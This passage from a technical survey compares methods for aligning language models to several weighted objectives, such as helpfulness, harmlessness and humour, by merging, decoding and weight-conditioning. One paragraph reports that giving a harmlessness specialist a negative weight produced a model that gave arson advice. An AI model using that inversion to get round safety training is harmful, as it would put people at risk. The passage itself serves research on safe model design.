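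For improvement directions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), user weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and $c = 0.8$, the correction initially has weights of 0.72 and 0.28. The cap lowers the first weight to 0.4. The table gives the resulting gains per unit of step size.

| Update | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient only | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| With the original correction | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With RACO's capped correction | 0.43 | 0.74 |

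Both corrections help the neglected objective, partly because they make the step longer. The capped correction keeps more of the user's preference for objective 2 and improves the user's weighted sum by 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the original. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and a small enough step size, the cap never reduces the guaranteed improvement in the weighted loss at each step.

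They also prove that any point to which RACO converges is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the user's weighted loss. The weights therefore help determine where training stops, as they do in ordinary training on a weighted sum. RACO can stop only where ordinary training on the weighted loss could also stop, so its advantage must come from taking a better path, which may lead to a better stationary point or make more progress in a limited number of steps.

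Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. They scored each model by how strongly it favoured the winning summary on each objective. With a weight of 0.8 on either objective, the baselines generally improved on that objective and got worse on the other, while RACO improved on both. When the objectives disagree on a pair, the two scores add up to 1, so a model can raise both averages only by doing better on pairs where one summary wins on both objectives, and RACO seems to have learned more from those pairs.

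In the safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails and asked GPT-5.1 to compare the responses, with instructions to prioritise harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's responses won 53% to 77% of comparisons with the baselines. At lower weights on helpfulness, some of its win rates fell below 50%, to as low as 43%. They attribute this to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade the judge's instructions did not favour. They also had to tune $c$ for each kind of model, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models.

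## Combining specialist models

MORLHF requires a training run for every weight vector. A developer can use less compute by training one specialist for each objective and combining the specialists afterwards, for whatever weights a user wants. With two objectives, two runs are enough for any number of weight vectors. The developer can average the specialists' parameters to get a single model, or run all the specialists and combine their probabilities for each next token.

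### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the parameters. They make one copy of an instruction-following model for each reward and train each copy on its own reward by reinforcement learning. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of specialist $i$, the model for weights $\mathbf{w}$ has parameters

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\theta_i.$$

The merged model has the same size and speed as a single specialist. If users can't say how much weight they give each reward, the developer can build several merged models and keep the one that does best on validation prompts.

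There is no general reason why the average of two networks should work at all. Two networks that start from different random parameters may use the same parameter for unrelated purposes, and their average is usually useless. The method therefore assumes that the specialists stay close enough to a shared starting point. For any merging coefficients $c_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one, it assumes that every objective $k$ satisfies

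$$V_k\Big(\sum_i c_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i c_i V_k(\theta_i).$$

This property is called linear mode connectivity. The right-hand side is the average reward from choosing specialist $i$ with probability $c_i$ for each prompt, so the property requires the merged model to be at least as good on every objective as this random choice between the specialists.

That alone would not put merged models on the frontier, which may lie well above the straight line between two specialists. Rame and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that the merged models cover all the best trade-offs that the same fine-tuning procedure could reach. They prove that both assumptions hold approximately for certain quadratic rewards, and rely on experiments for other cases.

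In its language experiments, "Rewarded Soups" trained LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models and compared merging with MORLHF. It measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. For news summaries, with rewards for completeness and factual accuracy, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for MORLHF. Merging was slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts, at 1.176 against 1.186, and the two methods tied at 0.140 on image captions.

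Merging also beat MORLHF at image generation, where the rewards were two models of aesthetic taste. A merged model with 10% or 20% of one specialist outscored the other specialist on the reward that other specialist was trained on. In a simulated walking task, however, MORLHF with equal weights did slightly better than merging. When the rewards were for locating small, medium and large objects in pictures, an equal average of the specialists only matched the starting model.

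Many of the language tasks were fairly easy tests of combining specialists, because both reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Specialists trained on such similar rewards will probably diverge less than specialists trained for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Multiplying probabilities

The KL penalty allows an exact way of combining specialists. A specialist trained to the optimum on reward $r_i$ gives response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r_i(y)/\beta)$, so $\exp(r_i(y)/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_i(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum gives

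$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

If the weights sum to one, the reference policy drops out of the formula. The best policy is then the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, rescaled to sum to one. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) build a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD) on this result and extend it to penalties other than KL divergence.

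When the weights don't sum to one, combining the specialists also requires the reference policy. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of 1 each, and the reference policy refuses twice as often as it answers in full. If both responses earn the same total reward, the best policy keeps that two-to-one ratio, as it does with weights of one half. Multiplying the two specialists together without dividing by the reference policy would count that policy twice and make the ratio four to one.

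As a check, the table shows the two specialists and two ways of combining them, with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, for the three responses to the risky request. It assumes $\beta = 0.1$, equal probabilities in the reference policy, and the guarded answer B at (0.4, 0.4).

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
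| Product | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Plain average | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.399 |

The product matches the policy that training directly on the weighted sum would give. The plain average amounts to choosing a specialist at random for each prompt. On the training objective, which includes the KL penalty, the average scores 0.479 and the product scores 0.514.

The difference between averaging the specialists' probabilities and multiplying them matters more when a good compromise exists. If response B earns 0.6 on both rewards, each specialist produces it less than 2% of the time, because another response scores higher on that specialist's own objective. An equal-weight average also produces B less than 2% of the time. The product produces it 58% of the time, because multiplying favours responses to which neither specialist assigns a very low probability. Both rewards then average 0.56, compared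 with 0.50 for the plain average.

The formula also works with negative weights, provided the weights still sum to one, and this creates a safety problem. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist with weights ranging from 2 and −1 to 5 and −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the helpfulness specialist alone to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. A harmlessness specialist contains the information needed to be harmful, so a developer who lets users set the weights has to block negative ones. Parameter averaging failed in the same test, repeating a single word from weights of 3 and −2 onwards.

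### One token at a time

The product formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Multiplying the specialists' next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step does not give quite the same policy. The correct probability of a next token $s$ after the text so far, $h$, is proportional to

$$\prod_i \pi_i(s\mid h)^{w_i} \times Z(h,s),$$

where $Z(h,s)$ adds up the weighted products for every possible continuation after $s$. It equals 1 if the specialists agree about how to continue, and it shrinks as they disagree. Nobody can compute it for a real model, so MOD leaves it out.

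Suppose two equally weighted specialists both start with "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After "yes" they agree on what comes next. After "no" there are two possible endings, and one specialist gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Then $Z$ is 1 after "yes" and $2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1} = 0.6$ after "no", so the correct policy starts with "yes" 62.5% of the time. The token-by-token version starts with "yes" 50% of the time, because its choice of first token doesn't account for the disagreement that follows "no".

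Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the level of tokens may reduce performance. Their algorithm chooses the token with the highest combined probability instead of sampling. They prove that the whole response with the highest combined probability is the most likely under the reference policy among all responses with at least the same weighted reward, but choosing the best token at each step may not find that response. Since the method doesn't define a distribution to sample from, they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference policy. They show sample responses instead, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher reward came from a better trade-off or from moving further from the reference policy.

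Real specialists are not exactly optimal either. If every response's log-probability is within $L$ of its ideal value, and the specialists' divergences from the reference policy are at most $C$, the product's divergence from the best policy is at most $2e^C L$. This bound is useful only for short responses, because errors can add up across tokens. An error of 0.01 per token can reach 2 over 200 tokens, which makes the bound at least 4.

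### Tests against averaging

For their main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained three LLaMA-2-7B specialists, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives the results with a weight of 0.33 on each objective. The last row is calculated from the specialists' own scores.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
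| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Random choice of specialist | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The averaged model is worse than a random choice on harmlessness and humour, so linear mode connectivity does not hold here. Shi and colleagues report that MOD improves on averaging by 12.8%, but the percentage means little because the zero points of reward models are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would reduce the improvement to about 4% without changing either model.

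Across the ten weightings tested, MOD had the higher weighted score in seven and averaging in three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. The averaged model was more helpful at every weighting, while MOD's was more harmless and funnier, so neither dominated the other. When only two of the rewards were combined, MOD's frontier lay above averaging's for all three pairs, but MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

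MOD can also combine models that averaging can't, such as a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter general assistants. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems and 44% of school mathematics problems, while the coding model alone solved 41.7% and 33%. But one of the assistants alone solved 49.5% of the mathematics problems. With equal weights, the combination solved only 22% of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

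These models don't share a reference policy, so the proof does not apply directly. The product is the best policy relative to a weighted product of their starting models, which may or may not be a sensible reference.

### When averaging fails

If the specialists differ only in their last linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits, which are the scores a network turns into probabilities. Averaging the logits multiplies the probabilities, each raised to its weight, so the two methods are equivalent in this case. When fine-tuning changes all the layers only slightly, the logits still change almost linearly with the parameters, so averaging the parameters should come close to MOD. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that combining the models' predictions did somewhat better than averaging their parameters, but took twice as much computation at inference.

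The connection no longer holds when the changes are larger. Shi and colleagues construct a two-layer network with three possible responses, in which specialist $i$ uses one unit in each layer to raise the score of response $i$ by 1. Merging scales both units by the coefficient $c_i$, so the score of response $i$ becomes $c_i^2$ instead of $c_i$. For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy requires scores that are 1/3 apart, so the coefficients would have to be at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82. These sum to more than one, so no average of the specialists gives the best policy.

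They also reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last two layers of a trained specialist. Because the two sets are multiplied together, the sign changes cancelled and the specialist behaved exactly as before, but averaging it with another specialist gave noticeably worse results. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs this way, but the experiment shows that averaging depends on how a network stores what it has learned, while MOD depends only on the network's outputs.

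### Mixing the rewards before training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, locate a different problem in the training of the specialists, each of which ignores all objectives but one. Their example has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and averaging them equally gives the merged point (2, 0). The best point under equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls four times as fast as the first when $y$ moves away from its optimum. The average reward is −3.5 at the merged point and −2.6 at the best one. The merged point isn't Pareto optimal, since (1.6, −0.26) is better on both rewards. Rewarded Soups proves that merging is approximately optimal for a class of quadratic rewards that includes this example, so the approximation can be poor.

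Part of the loss comes from using the reward weights as merging coefficients. Putting 0.71 on the second specialist instead of 0.5 raises the average reward from −3.5 to −2.86. To improve further, Xie and colleagues train each specialist on a mixture of the rewards. One maximises $0.6r_1+0.4r_2$ and the other $0.4r_1+0.6r_2$. Their equal average is about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal.

In general, each specialist puts a share $s$ on its main reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The merging coefficients are those for which the specialists' weight vectors combine to give the user's. With two objectives, the coefficient of the first specialist is

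$$c_1 = \frac{w_1-(1-s)}{2s-1}, \qquad c_2 = 1-c_1.$$

If $s = 0.7$ and the user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. If the user cares only about the first objective, the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75, which extrapolates beyond the specialists instead of averaging them. Linear mode connectivity doesn't cover such models. A larger $s$ avoids extrapolation for more users but makes the specialists more like models trained on a single reward. Xie and colleagues choose among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each version for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes.

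Their tests with LLaMA-2-7B gave the following hypervolumes, where higher is better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

On the summaries, a single model that takes target rewards in its prompt scored even higher, at 1.23, although it did much worse than all three methods on the other tasks. With a smaller model that answered questions at length, Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of objectives, by 0.35 to 0.28, 0.86 to 0.82 and 0.20 to 0.17. It also had larger hypervolumes than MORLHF, but the MORLHF frontiers contained only two or three points each, compared with nine to eleven for Bone Soups, and extra points can increase a hypervolume but never reduce it.

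The mixed rewards may not account for the whole gain. Xie and colleagues also move each merged model 10% to 50% further from the starting model, tuning the amount on validation data. This resembles weakening the KL penalty, which would raise rewards under any method. The merging coefficients also matter, because when they merged the mixed specialists using the user's weights directly, the result was worse than Rewarded Soups on one pair of objectives and only slightly better on the other two.

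### Filtering the preference data

A third proposal changes the training data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VC-Soup* that specialists become hard to merge because the objectives conflict in their training pairs. In many pairs, the response people found more helpful is also the more harmful one, so the helpfulness specialist also learns to be harmful.

For each pair, they compute how much better the preferred response scores on every objective, after putting the reward models on a common scale. These gaps form a vector $\mathbf{g}$, and the consistency score is the cosine of its angle with the vector of all ones:

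$$\frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}.$$

A pair of responses with gaps of 2 and 0.5 on two objectives scores 0.86, and a pair with gaps of 2 and −1 scores 0.32. For two objectives, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the preferred response is better on both. Xu and colleagues use DPO to train a specialist on each filtered dataset. They then average the specialists' parameters with many sets of coefficients and discard any merged model that another dominates.

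They tested the two steps separately with LLaMA-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Merged, no filtering | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Filtered helpfulness specialist | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Filtered harmlessness specialist | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| VC-Soup | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. The filtered helpfulness specialist alone dominates the unfiltered merged model, and merging then improves it on both objectives.

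The results give less support to the explanation that filtering makes specialists easier to average. Without filtering, the merged model scored −0.01 on harmlessness, while a random choice between the two specialists, with odds set to match the merged model's helpfulness, would score about −1.87. Averaging therefore worked well both with and without filtering, and the filtered version may perform better mainly because its specialists are better balanced before they are merged.

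With honesty as a third objective, VC-Soup scored higher than ordinary merging on helpfulness (2.617 versus 1.277), harmlessness (0.106 versus −1.381) and honesty (4.439 versus 0.678). GPT-4 also preferred VC-Soup's responses to those of every baseline in the two-objective tests.

Like POLPO, the method learns only from comparisons that involve no trade-off, which reduces its range. Raising the threshold moved the frontier outwards but made it shorter. The most harmless specialist in the table scores 1.115 for harmlessness without filtering and 0.710 with it, so a user who cares only about that objective is better off with the unfiltered one.

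### Memory, speed and compatibility

| Method | Full training runs | Models run per response | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | one per weight vector | one | weights known before training |
| Averaging | one per objective | one | same architecture and starting model |
| MOD | one per objective | one per objective | same vocabulary |

A seven-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so running MOD with three separate specialists needs about 42 gigabytes, and each token takes three times as much computation as with one model. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a shared base model, remove most of the extra memory but not the extra computation. With averaging, the developer can keep the specialists on disk and load only the merged model.

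Averaging is less convenient when many users want different weights at once, because each weight vector needs its own set of parameters. MOD applies the weights only after the specialists have computed their probabilities, so one batch can serve users with different weights.

Lee and colleagues object that all these methods use a rule for combining models to produce the intermediate trade-offs and never train on them. MOD's rule is exact only if the specialists are perfect and the rule is applied to the probabilities of whole responses, and averaging has no comparable guarantee. A developer can check either method with one more training run, by training a model on equally weighted rewards and seeing whether it dominates the combined one.

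## One model that takes the weights as input

A developer who combines specialists never trains on the trade-offs between them. The alternative is to train one model on the whole range, with the weight vector as an extra input. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{w})$, and a single set of parameters $\theta$ has to serve every user. In most methods of this kind, each training step draws a weight vector from a distribution $p$ over the simplex, gives it to the model along with a prompt, and scores the response by those weights. Training then maximises the average weighted reward,

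$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w}))\big].$$

If one network can represent the best policy for every weight vector, and $p$ covers the whole simplex, perfect training finds a best policy for essentially every weight vector, whatever the choice of $p$. Real networks and training runs fall short of this, so the choice of $p$ affects the result. The result also depends on whether the model receives the instruction as a list of target scores, a list of weights in the prompt, or a change to its parameters.

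### Asking for particular scores

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training. The method, RiC, starts from an existing dataset of prompts and responses. Reward models score every response. The developer rescales each reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rounds the scores to one decimal place, and adds them to the prompt. The model then learns to reproduce the response from the prompt and scores. Bad responses are also useful, because they teach the model what low-scoring responses look like.

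Few responses in the dataset score well on every reward, so a second stage creates more. The model gets prompts that request a random target for one reward and the maximum for the others. The reward models score its responses, and the developer discards those that score at or below a threshold on every reward, such as the 70th percentile of each. Training continues on the remaining responses and the original data filtered in the same way.

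Users think in weights rather than scores, so RiC has to convert their weights into target scores. Suppose both rewards range from −2 to 2. A linear conversion turns equal weights into targets of (0, 0), which correspond to a mediocre response. Yang and colleagues instead set the target to the maximum for any reward with a weight of at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of objectives, and lower it linearly toward the minimum for smaller weights. Equal weights then become (2, 2), and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become (2, 0.4). The developer has to know the range of each reward, and the model may never have been trained on a response that meets the targets.

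Yang and colleagues report that RiC reaches a better frontier than Rewarded Soups or MORLHF on assistant and summarisation tasks, using about 10% of MORLHF's GPU hours. When Lee and colleagues ran RiC on BeaverTails, it took about 20% of MORLHF's hours and covered less of the reward space than Rewarded Soups. One weakness of RiC is that its supervised training only teaches the model to imitate responses with the requested scores, so the model improves only as far as the second stage supplies better responses.

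### Writing the weights in the prompt

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which puts the weights at the start of the prompt. At each step, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and weights. Reward models score both responses without the weights as input. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one, and the model takes a DPO step on the pair.

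Suppose one response earns 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other earns 0.4 and 0.8. The first is preferred when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.55, and the second is preferred below that. The model learns to follow the weights from pairs like this, where the preferred response changes with the weights. If one response is better on both rewards, it is preferred under any weights. Training on such a pair can improve the model's responses but doesn't teach it to use the weights.

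The method needs a rough range for each reward, because Gupta and colleagues rescale the scores to between about 0 and 1 before weighting them. They tested it on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, with one task on helpfulness and harmlessness and another on summaries. The method's frontier dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a version of prompt conditioning trained by reinforcement learning. In the abstract they claim this for all the baselines, but in the results section they make an exception for an average of two specialists trained with online DPO, which reached the highest score on each individual reward.

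Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's spread of trade-offs on LLaMA-2-7B. After four epochs, their models still behaved much the same at every weighting. They trained low-rank adapters, whereas the original work used longer, full-parameter training on what they describe as a larger model. They attribute the failure to their own setting rather than to the method, and suspect that MO-ODPO depends on a starting model whose responses already vary along both objectives.

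He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt, but add a term that ties the rewards to them. Their method, MOC, trains with PPO on the weighted reward and subtracts a penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m(\tilde V_i - w_i)^2 - 0.1\Big),$$

where $\tilde V_i$ is the average reward on objective $i$ after rescaling. The balance between the two terms comes from multiple-gradient descent, applied to advantages instead of gradients to save computation, much as in PAMA. The developer chooses a finite set of weight vectors for training but doesn't need the reward ranges, because the algorithm keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each reward.

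The penalty is meant to keep the trade-offs from clustering. To illustrate this, He and colleagues simulate a fisherman who spends each of 200 steps fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success at either. The expected total of fish and wood is always 100, so the frontier is a straight line and a weighted sum is highest at one end unless the weights are equal. Models trained on fixed weighted sums mostly collected one good, while a single MOC model collected fish and wood in roughly the requested proportions.

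However, the rescaling turns an average score into 1 and a score one standard deviation below average into 0.5. A model with average scores that receives equal weights therefore has an error of 0.25, above the 0.1 allowance, so the penalty pushes both rewards down. The penalty helps by setting a target gap between the rewards, which is 1.2 standard deviations for weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.9. This fell to 6.3 without the penalty and to 1.9 without the weighted reward, so the penalty works only alongside a term that pushes rewards up.

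With LLaMA-2-7B, MOC's hypervolume for humour and helpfulness was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for MORLHF and 6.7 for RiC. For harmlessness and helpfulness it was 10.2, compared with 9.0 for MORLHF and 9.3 for RiC. The comparison with MORLHF favours MOC because MOC's frontier had eleven weightings and MORLHF's had only five. MOC also handled weights between those it had trained on. With three objectives, its hypervolume was nearly twice RiC's, but its rewards followed the weights less closely. The rank correlation between weight and reward was 0.83 for harmlessness and only 0.51 for helpfulness.

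### Building the weights into the parameters

Under a KL penalty, the log-probability of a response under the best policy is linear in the reward weights, apart from a normalising constant. A prompt-conditioned model has to learn this relation from numbers written as text. Multiplying some of the model's parameters by the weights directly may be easier.

*Panacea* (2024) does this with low-rank adapters. For a layer with parameter matrix $W_0$, it uses

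$$W_0 + L\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\ s w_1,\dots,s w_m)\,R,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are thin matrices. Training adjusts $L$, $R$, the numbers $\sigma_j$ and the scale $s$, while the weights $w_i$ come from the user. Each objective thus has its own direction of change in every layer, and its weight determines how far the layer moves in that direction. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an extra objective adds 8,192 parameters to the existing 16.8 million. The $\sigma_j$ and $s$ start at zero, so the model initially behaves like the reference policy.

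At each training step, Panacea draws a weight vector, inserts it into all the attention and feed-forward layers, and trains on the combined objective. According to Lee and colleagues, the draws are uniform over the simplex, with extra probability on the corners. The developer must choose this distribution beforehand and be able to change the model's parameters during use. In Lee and colleagues' tests on harmlessness and helpfulness, Panacea covered more of reward space than RiC but less than Rewarded Soups.

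Conditional Language Policy (CLP), also from 2024, is closer to Rewarded Soups. It keeps separate copies of some parameters for each objective and blends them according to the weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) places this blending in the attention layers. Rewarded Soups blends the specialists only after training, but CLP draws new weights uniformly from the simplex during training and updates the blended model, so training improves the blends that users will get. Gupta and colleagues report that CLP performs about as well when the objectives share most of their parameters, and that also writing the weights in the prompt can make the model follow them better.

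Like Rewarded Soups, both methods have the drawback that each weight vector needs its own parameters at inference, whereas a prompt-conditioned model only has to process a few more tokens.

### Which weights to train on

Developers often draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_i w_i^{\alpha_i-1}$. With all $\alpha_i$ equal to 1, every point of the simplex is equally likely. Larger values concentrate the draws near equal weights, and smaller ones move them towards the corners. The table shows the effect for two objectives. Its last column is for a model that can give only the full explanation, worth (1, 0), or the refusal, worth (0, 1), and shows how much more average weighted reward the model gets by following the weights than by always giving the same response.

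| $(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ | First weight from 0.3 to 0.7 | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Gain from following the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 26% | 41% | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| (5, 5) | 80% | 0.2% | 0.12 |

If most draws are near the centre, following the weights adds little reward, and the model may learn to give the same response whatever the weights. If most are near the corners, learning a compromise adds little reward. The improved guarded answer, at (0.6, 0.6), is the best response for 47% of the weights drawn with parameters (5, 5) but 13% of those drawn with (0.5, 0.5).

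Lee and colleagues compared these three distributions on HH-RLHF, with the weights in the prompt. Sampling near the centre with (5, 5) was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where it collapsed the frontier. Tuning the distribution on one pair of objectives would therefore have led to a bad choice for the other.

Gupta and colleagues had found a similar reversal with MO-ODPO. On helpfulness and harmlessness, small values of $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, large values made the model give nearly the same response at every weighting. Their best values of $\alpha$ were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

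An average can also hide poor performance on rarely sampled weights. Suppose good trade-offs are hard to learn for 10% of the sampled weights. If a change to the model improves performance by 0.1 on the other 90% and reduces it by 0.1 on this 10%, the average rises by 0.08. Training would still move the model in that direction, although some users would be worse off.

### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues therefore change the distribution during training. Their method, MAESTRO, trains the policy against an adversary, a second algorithm that adjusts the Dirichlet parameters to make the average weighted reward as low as possible:

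$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w}))\big].$$

This applies a max-min rule to weight vectors instead of objectives. Training starts from uniform sampling. In each round, the model first answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. From the scores, the adversary estimates $g_i$, the rate at which the average would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and updates

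$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5, $\alpha_i$ falls by about 5%. If $g_i$ is negative, $\alpha_i$ grows. Sampling therefore shifts towards weights under which the model scores badly. The model then answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and takes a PPO step on the weighted reward.

The adversary uses a smoothed rank within the batch instead of the raw reward, so a reward with a wide range can't dominate the adversary's update, and the developer doesn't need to know the ranges. The policy still trains on the raw weighted sum, so the spread of each reward also affects what a given weight means.

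Even a perfectly trained model can score low under some weights. If the full explanation and the refusal are the only available responses, such a model scores 1 at either corner and 0.5 at equal weights. The adversary would keep shifting towards equal weights even though the model had nothing left to learn there. Looking for the largest shortfall from the best attainable score would be more precise, but it would require knowing the best score for every weight vector. Lee and colleagues found that their models scored much lower near the centre than at the corners, and they take this as evidence that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts.

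### Tests on LLaMA-2-7B

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, where the objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and on Reddit posts, where they were summary quality and faithfulness. Given one BeaverTails prompt about which animals a person can hunt for fun, the model listed several when all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

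The table shows the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, in hours on an A100 GPU, and the average hypervolume over five runs. The first two hypervolume columns are for BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues plot MORLHF's frontiers but give no hypervolumes for them.

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
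| MORLHF, 11 weightings | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

The gap between MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and MAESTRO comes mostly from the number of training runs. MORLHF needs eleven, Rewarded Soups two and MAESTRO one. With three objectives, Rewarded Soups would need a third run, so MAESTRO's advantage should grow.

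MAESTRO leads clearly on the two BeaverTails pairs. It also has the highest weighted reward at its worst weighting on both pairs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, for example, it scores 0.76, against 0.41 for Bone Soups. On summaries it effectively ties with Bone Soups in hypervolume, and both Panacea and Bone Soups have a higher average weighted reward. The two summary rewards hardly conflict, so an adversary has little to exploit.

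In the plots, MAESTRO matches or exceeds MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting. A dedicated model could learn whatever policy the single model follows at that weighting, so MAESTRO could not exceed MORLHF if both had the same training objective and every run found the best policy its network could represent. Therefore, either the MORLHF runs fell short of their optimum, or some difference in the effective training objective favoured MAESTRO. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues argue that the same $\beta$ restrains a shared model more strongly, because each reward acts at only part of its full strength on parameters that serve all the weightings. They obtained better frontiers by lowering $\beta$, although they also let the model move further from the reference policy in those runs.

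One experiment suggests that MAESTRO models learn to respond to weights in general. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a frontier for humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed. Given the same prompts, the starting model covered about a fifth to a quarter of that range.

All of these are the developers' own tests, and they use one base model, LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023. Panacea had no code that would run in Lee and colleagues' setting, so they wrote their own version. They also omitted the extrapolation step from Bone Soups. The ranking of the other methods also differs between papers. RiC beat Rewarded Soups in tests by Yang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, but lost to it on BeaverTails in Lee and colleagues' tests. It fell further behind when Lee and colleagues re-scored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on.

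### What the guarantee assumes

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. It assumes that some parameter setting $\theta^*$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best weighted reward for every weight vector at once:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{w},$$

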